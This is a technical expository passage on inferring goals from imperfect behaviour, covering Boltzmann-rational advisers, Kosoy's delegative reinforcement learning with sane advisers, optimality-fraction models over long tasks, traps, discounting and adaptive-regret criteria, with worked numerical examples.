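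A higher x reduces the loss from delegating but increases the loss from acting alone. The two exponents are equal when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. The total loss is then about t^(2/3)/β, which approaches zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). If the horizon increases from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000, β has to rise by a factor of more than 100 for the loss to shrink.

Avoiding traps alone requires much less than this. In the all-or-nothing quiz, where utility is also at most 1, β had to increase by only 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. Kosoy's learner needs a better adviser because it also has to learn which ordinary actions are best, and each delegation can reduce its utility.

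Another reader asked how such an adviser could be safe, since a soft maximiser gives every action some probability, including ones that lead to a trap. Kosoy replied that the probability of falling into the trap is positive but approaches zero as the horizon grows. In her example, action 0 leads to a trap with no further reward, action 1 earns nothing for one step, and action 2 earns 1. At t = 1,000, the threshold t^(2/3) is 100. An adviser with β = 100 takes action 2 about 52.5% of the time and action 1 about 47.5%, because choosing action 1 loses only 1/1,000 of the total reward. The same adviser takes action 0 about twice in 10⁴⁴ choices.

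This adviser earns only a little more than half of the attainable utility when left alone. The learner does better by delegating for a while and then always taking the action the adviser chose most often. The example also shows how strange the Boltzmann assumption is over a long horizon, since few real advisers are almost indifferent between earning something and earning nothing, yet practically incapable of a disastrous mistake.

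The reader objected that any positive probability of a trap should make regret grow in proportion to time. Kosoy agreed that this is true of a fixed policy, but in her theorem both the learner's policy and the adviser's depend on t, so the adviser for a longer horizon is more careful. The result therefore doesn't guarantee anything about a person whose care stays the same as the task gets longer. She also called the assumptions about the adviser "unrealistically strong".

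### A merely sane adviser

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, replaces β with two conditions that don't become stricter as the horizon grows. They rest on an expansion of the action value for discount factors γ close to 1, where γ = e^(−1/t):

Q(s, a) = Q⁰(s, a) + (1 − γ) Q¹(s, a) + smaller terms.

Q⁰ is the part of the value that remains as the horizon becomes infinite, and a trap lowers it. Q¹ records losses that matter for only a limited time, such as one step without reward. An adviser is ε-sane if, after every possible history:

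1. every action the adviser has any chance of taking maximises Q⁰;
2. at least one action that maximises Q¹ among those that maximise Q⁰ has a probability greater than ε.

In the three-action example, a sane adviser never takes action 0 and takes action 2 with probability above ε. If ε is 1%, the adviser may waste nearly 99% of its steps on action 1. A Boltzmann adviser with any finite β fails the first condition whenever a trap is available, because the exponential rule gives every action a positive probability.

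The theorem requires less everyday competence, but the learner must observe the reward directly, so it no longer infers a goal from behaviour. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, and a finite list of candidate environments with a known sane adviser policy for each. The learner's shortfall is then at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), so making the horizon 16 times as long halves the bound.

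Michael Cohen objected in the comments that the theorem seems to cover only *ergodic* environments, in which every state can be reached from every other, because a step in the proof discards unreachable states. The objection seems mistaken, because that step discards only states that can't be reached from the starting state. A trap the learner could fall into is reachable, so it remains.

The first condition is harder to accept for real people. Kosoy extends the definition to environments with "corrupt" states, in which the advice and the reward signal become unreliable. She acknowledges that the requirement is still unrealistic for humans, because the adviser must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. *New paper* (2019), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summary of a later version of this work, mentions a variant in which the learner can mitigate catastrophes that the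 adviser could not mitigate alone.

### Signs of failure and the price of repairs

The simplest check is to estimate β separately for each task length, using the same unit of utility throughout. If β clearly rises or falls with length, a single β will give wrong forecasts. The cause may be that people check their work, that errors persist, that the data mix different people, or that the assumed stakes are wrong.

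Clustered errors help narrow down why β rises with length. In the group with exponentially distributed error rates, 47% of students win with 100 questions. If every student had the same chance and separate runs were independent, 22% would win two runs in a row. In this group 31% do, because the same careful students tend to win both. If pairs of successes are no more common than they would be by chance but β still rises with length, checking or a change in effort is a more likely explanation than differences between students.

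Making β a function of the situation, as Lerner does, can reproduce any trend across the lengths the observer has measured, but forecasts for other lengths depend on the choice of function. Suppose the estimates of β are 4.55 at T = 10 and 5.5 at T = 100. If β rises linearly with the logarithm of length, it reaches 6.45 at T = 1,000, and the student wins 21% of runs. If it rises linearly with length, it reaches 15, and she wins almost every run. The observer would need data from a third length to tell which function is better.

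Data from long tasks take a lot of effort to collect, and failures provide little information. If a student loses all 20 of her runs at T = 1,000, the observer can conclude with 95% confidence only that her β is below about 6.2. A student with a β of 6.2 would still win 82% of runs at T = 100. Recording where the first mistake occurs helps, because it shows how many questions she answered correctly before it.

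Giving each person a separate β deals with a mixture of people, but requires enough runs from each person at task lengths where they sometimes win and sometimes lose. It doesn't help when one person's errors persist. The policy distribution can handle persistent errors, but it requires a known reward function and heavy computation. For Overcooked, Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network to represent the distribution on each layout, drew 50,000 policies from it, and trained another network on the resulting games to predict the next action. The results also depend on the base distribution, which determines how many repeated mistakes count as a habit.

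## Long tasks: how the optimality-fraction model fails

As a task gets longer, requiring a fixed share of the attainable utility restricts each step less. Suppose a student answers 10,000 questions in the additive task, and the observer takes the worst possible paper, worth 0, as the baseline. With α = 0.95, the model allows her to get any 500 questions wrong, even in a row. On a 20-question paper, it would allow only one error. With random choice as the baseline, she can guess at 500 of the 10,000 questions or get 250 wrong.

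Discounting changes which steps a person can fail and still qualify. Suppose every step offers the same reward, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. The first 10 steps then account for 9.6% of the attainable utility, and everything after the first 230 steps accounts for 9.9%. With α = 0.9 and a baseline of zero, a person could earn nothing on one of these stretches, but not both, and still qualify if she did everything else perfectly.

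Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, give an example in which someone plans a pointless loss. At each step she can let a game continue and lose nothing, or end it and lose 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a plan to end the game at step 230 loses only 0.099 when measured from the start, so it is within 0.1 of the best plan. But when she gets to step 230, ending the game still loses her the full 1.

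How much this matters depends on why the analyst discounts. As Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, discounting can account for the chance that the task ends at each step. If that chance is 1%, the person has only about a 10% chance of reaching step 230, so giving the later steps little weight is reasonable. If the analyst discounts only to keep an endless sum finite, that reason for neglecting later steps doesn't apply.

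The other common criterion for endless tasks, the long-run average reward, does not depend on any finite stretch of the task. Someone who gets the first million questions wrong and all later ones right has the same average as someone who makes no mistakes, so she qualifies even at α = 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) criticises the criterion for ignoring short-term costs in this way. Dewanto and Gallagher add that if a task ends in a state that gives zero reward forever, every policy has an average of 0. V* then equals the baseline, and the share is undefined.

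A stricter criterion, bias optimality, adds up the differences between each step's reward and the long-run average. Under this criterion, the student's bad start would count as a loss of a million points. But an endless task has no finite total reward to divide by, so the observer can't express that loss as a fraction of the optimum.

### Goals that differ only on the free steps

Suppose the student gets all 10,000 questions right. An observer who assumes α = 0.95 can't rule out that she wanted wrong answers to the last 500, because she would still have answered 95% of the questions as she wanted. The same is true of any other set of up to 500 questions. Watching more perfect students doesn't help, because their papers are identical to hers.

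Imperfect students can reveal more about their goal if the observer knows exactly how imperfect they are. Suppose three students share a goal, which is to give either the right or the wrong answer to each question, with every question counting equally. Each student answers a different block of 500 questions wrongly. If they all want right answers, each achieves exactly 95% of the possible score. Any other goal would put at least one of them below 95%, because wanting a wrong answer in one student's block lowers the scores of the other two, who answered that question correctly. An observer who knows that α = 0.95 can therefore identify the true goal. But if the observer can assume only α = 0.90, the students may again want wrong answers to any 500 questions.

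*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives a general condition under which a new demonstrator is certain to narrow the set of possible reward functions. Rewards are nonnegative and add up to 1 over all combinations of situation and action. The limit on the new demonstrator's shortfall must be below

(share of her time spent on new combinations) / (number of combinations already observed),

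where time in the distant future counts for less. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 combinations and she spends 10% of her time on new ones, the limit must be below 0.002. With 100 combinations in all, that is a fifth of the average reward. A looser limit may also narrow the set, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

The same work includes a test in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, so none was close to optimal, but together they covered all 20. The test measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward function. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum entropy method improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, although it used a fixed β of 1 for everyone. So demonstrators with different weaknesses can make up for each other's free steps, but the observer needs a limit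 on each one's shortfall. If the limits are unknown, the paper suggests tuning them, starting with loose values and tightening them.

Even a perfect demonstrator leaves some uncertainty about the reward in an endless task. Kosoy notes that small changes in reward that happen only a bounded number of times may not affect the optimal policy, in which case they could not be inferred from behaviour.

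### Late slips and traps

The model is very strict if only a perfect paper on the same 10,000 questions wins a prize. A student who gets 9,999 right earns 0, the same as a student who gets everything wrong. A student who is right 99.99% of the time wins in 37% of runs, but one who is right 99.9% of the time wins in only about one run in 22,000, so her share is almost the same as a guesser's.

Repeating the task soon becomes impractical. If one run takes three months, the 738 runs that guarantee an estimate within ±0.05 would take one person about 184 years. Ten failures in a row would take two and a half years and still be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. An observer could test 738 people once each, but this would estimate the group's average, not any one person's competence.

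Traps cause the same problem even when a task gives utility along the way. Suppose each step gives 1 unit of utility until the person falls into a trap, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening at each step. Measured from zero, her share of the attainable utility is on average 95% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and 10% over 10,000, although she is equally careful throughout. The result of a single run depends mostly on when she falls into a trap. In a run of 10,000 steps, she gets 1% of the attainable utility if she falls in after 100 steps and 99% if she falls in after 9,900.

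Sometimes nobody could have known how to avoid the trap. In Kosoy's example, one action leads permanently to a reward of −1 and another to a reward of +1, and the person can't find out which is which without trying one. Suppose that, given her evidence, one action has a 60% chance of being the good one. If she takes it, her expected reward is 0.2, compared with 0 for choosing at random. An observer who knows which action is good sets V* to 1 and gives her a share of 20%. If V* is instead the best expected utility available to someone with her information, her share is 100%.

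The second figure is clearly better for judging competence. Kosoy proposes the same kind of ratio for judging planning algorithms. But she points out that finding the best policy for an agent with limited information can be intractable when traps are possible, even with a few simple candidate environments.

### When attainable utility is unknown

For most long tasks, nobody can calculate V*, so the observer has to use a substitute. Suppose a shop manager earns 60 in a year, and choosing at random would earn 20. The best possible policy would earn 100, but the observer doesn't know that.

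| Used as V* | Value | Manager's share | Error in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best manager observed | 70 | 80% | Usually too high |
| Policy found by a planning program | 80 | 67% | Too high |
| True V* | 100 | 50% | None |
| Upper bound that assumes perfect knowledge of demand | 120 | 40% | Too low |

The best observed manager's score can also overestimate V*, because the highest score is partly luck. If 100 managers each have an expected result of 60, and luck adds a standard deviation of 10, the best of them will score about 85. If the true V* were 80, using 85 instead would make everyone's estimated share too low. A planning program avoids this problem if the observer can simulate its policy often enough to measure its average result. The program's own forecast of its results may be too high or too low.

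The safer substitute for V* depends on its purpose. The observer should use an upper bound when estimating α on a task with a known goal. The resulting α may be too low, but that is safer than an α so high that it excludes the true goal. The observer should use a lower bound when testing candidate goals against a fixed α, because an upper bound could make the person seem to fail at her real goal. But if the lower bound comes from a weak planning program, the person looks more competent at goals the program is bad at, which biases the observer toward those goals.

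Discounting makes an upper bound easier to find. The observer can find the best plan for the first τ steps and assume the largest possible reward, r_max, at every later step. Dewanto and Gallagher show that these later rewards add at most γ^τ r_max / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the total can't exceed 100, and the rewards after the first 459 steps add at most 1. But finding the best plan for 459 steps may still be far too hard.

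### Records that end before the payoff

An observer may also see too little of a task to know what the person obtained from it. In an essay on how inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 unit of utility by writing it, gains R by finishing it, and loses a little for each day she delays. She waits until the last day. They tested a model that assumed optimal choice with an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the estimate of R returned only to about its starting value.

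The optimality-fraction model handles the complete record better. Suppose R is 10 and each day's delay reduces the value of writing the paper by 0.1. Writing it on day 1 is worth 9, and writing it on day 9 is worth 8.2, or 91% of the possible gain over never writing it, so the model with α = 0.9 is consistent with Alice caring a great deal. But if the record stops after day 6, her share of the possible gain could be anything from 0, if she never writes the paper, to 93%, if she writes it the next day.

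The observer could add V* for the situation in which the record stops, but this assumes that Alice will do as well as possible from then on. It gives her credit for finishing the paper, even though the observer doesn't know whether she will.

Another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples is a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. The false theory that she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts her behaviour on 99% of days. If she valued each boring day equally, her share of the achievable value under this theory would also be 99%. A model with α = 0.95 therefore can't reject the theory even with all 100 days of data, because the 5% shortfall it allows covers day 100. If the record stops on day 99, the false theory fits perfectly, while under the true theory the observer has seen only the effort and none of the reward.

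Steinhardt and Evans also point out that observers often have short records of many people instead of a long record of one. Suppose 99 people are studying on a given day and one is taking an exam. They may all be following the same plan at different stages, or 99 may like studying and one may like exams. Long records can also have gaps. A student's online history may include months of reading but leave out the exam and the internship that followed.

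### Forgiving tasks

In some tasks, almost any sensible policy does well. Suppose a student cares only about passing an exam, and the pass mark is 60%. With ten questions, a student who is right 65% of the time passes in 75% of attempts, and one who is right 99% of the time almost always passes. With 1,000 questions, luck averages out and both pass more than 99.9% of the time, so their optimality fractions are practically equal. Their marks would not reliably reveal the difference in competence either, because a student who knows that 65% is enough has no reason to aim higher.

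Sometimes even random choice does well. If the worst policy is worth 0, random choice 98 and the best policy 100, random choice achieves 98% of the range from worst to best. Requiring at least 95% then excludes very little, and high scores are too common to be strong evidence of any goal. Measuring from random choice instead stretches the last two points over the whole scale. But if a single run can score anything from 0 to 100, guaranteeing an estimate of this new percentage to within 5 percentage points would take about 1.8 million runs.

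### Stricter requirements

An observer can reduce the number of free steps by requiring the share from every state the person might reach, requiring it in every segment of the task, or limiting the expected loss at every step. In the additive task with 10,000 questions, α = 0.95 and the worst paper as baseline, all of these versions still allow 500 expected errors in total. They differ in where the errors can fall:

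| Requirement | Errors allowed in the first 100 questions | Errors allowed in the last 100 | Chance of error allowed on the final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% overall | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 95% from every state onwards | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 95% in every block of 100 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Expected loss of at most 0.05 at every step | 5 | 5 | 5% |

Requiring 95% from every state prevents the student from giving up near the end, but it still allows her to make 100 errors early on, because they are a small share of the 10,000 questions ahead of her. In a discounted task, the observer must also value each loss as of the time it happens. Mailath and colleagues explain that Radner's condition covers every possible history but discounts losses back to the start, so it accepts the plan to lose 1 at step 230. Their condition counts that loss in full and rejects the plan.

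The stricter condition can exclude people who do very well. In one of Mailath and colleagues' examples, two players each earn 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. In the last round, either could gain 1 by defecting against a cooperator. With enough rounds and discounting, cooperating to the end satisfies Radner's condition. But if the permitted loss is below 1, only constant defection satisfies the stricter condition, even though it earns both players nothing.

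Requiring 95% accuracy in every block of 100 steps makes chance more of a problem. A student with 97% accuracy meets the requirement on average, but she will make more than five errors in about eight of the 100 blocks. An observer who rejects students after one bad block will therefore almost certainly reject her. Longer blocks reduce this risk but leave more steps unconstrained.

Research on learning algorithms also suggests that high standards for short segments can be unreasonable. According to *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020), Hazan and Seshadhri introduced *adaptive regret*, the largest regret over any unbroken interval, measured against the best fixed action for that interval. *Online Learning* (2019) explains that in the worst case adaptive regret grows at least as fast as √T, where T is the total number of steps. For 10,000 steps, √T is 100, so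 a limit of that size would allow an algorithm to incur the maximum loss on every step of a 100-step interval.

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) introduces algorithms with a regret limit proportional to √τ log T on an interval of length τ. Later work reduced this to √(τ log T). Ignoring constant factors, these limits allow losses of about 92 and 30 on a 100-step interval, far more than the five errors in the table. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) proves that in its setting no algorithm can adapt to every interval length in this way. An observer who expects a high share in every short segment may therefore reject people who are learning about as well as anyone could.

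Limiting the expected loss at every step leaves no step unconstrained, but checking the limit takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a student's error rate on one question is at most 5%, the observer needs 59 correct answers to that question in a row. For 10,000 questions, that is 590,000 answers. The limit also excludes a student who always gets one particular question wrong and all the others right. The repaired model therefore assumes much more about the pattern of mistakes than the original did.

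A compromise is to limit the number of losses above each size. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) objects that total regret doesn't distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, which in medicine might be rare serious complications and frequent mild side effects. For learning algorithms, it proposes limiting the number of episodes with a loss above ε, for every ε at once. An observer could similarly allow a person 500 losses above 0.1 but only five above 10. However, the observer would then have to justify a set of limits instead of a single α.

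None of these requirements makes the all-or-nothing task easier to score. With the worst paper as baseline, requiring the share from every state adds nothing, because a student with no errors so far is at least as likely to finish perfectly as she was at the start. A 5% limit on the chance of error at each step still allows the success rate to fall to 60% with ten questions and 0.6% with 100. Guaranteeing a 90% success rate over 10,000 questions requires limiting the chance of error to about one in 100,000 per question. Counting the right answers in each segment would give the student with 9,999 right answers nearly full marks, but it would measure her accuracy rather than how much she got of what she wanted.
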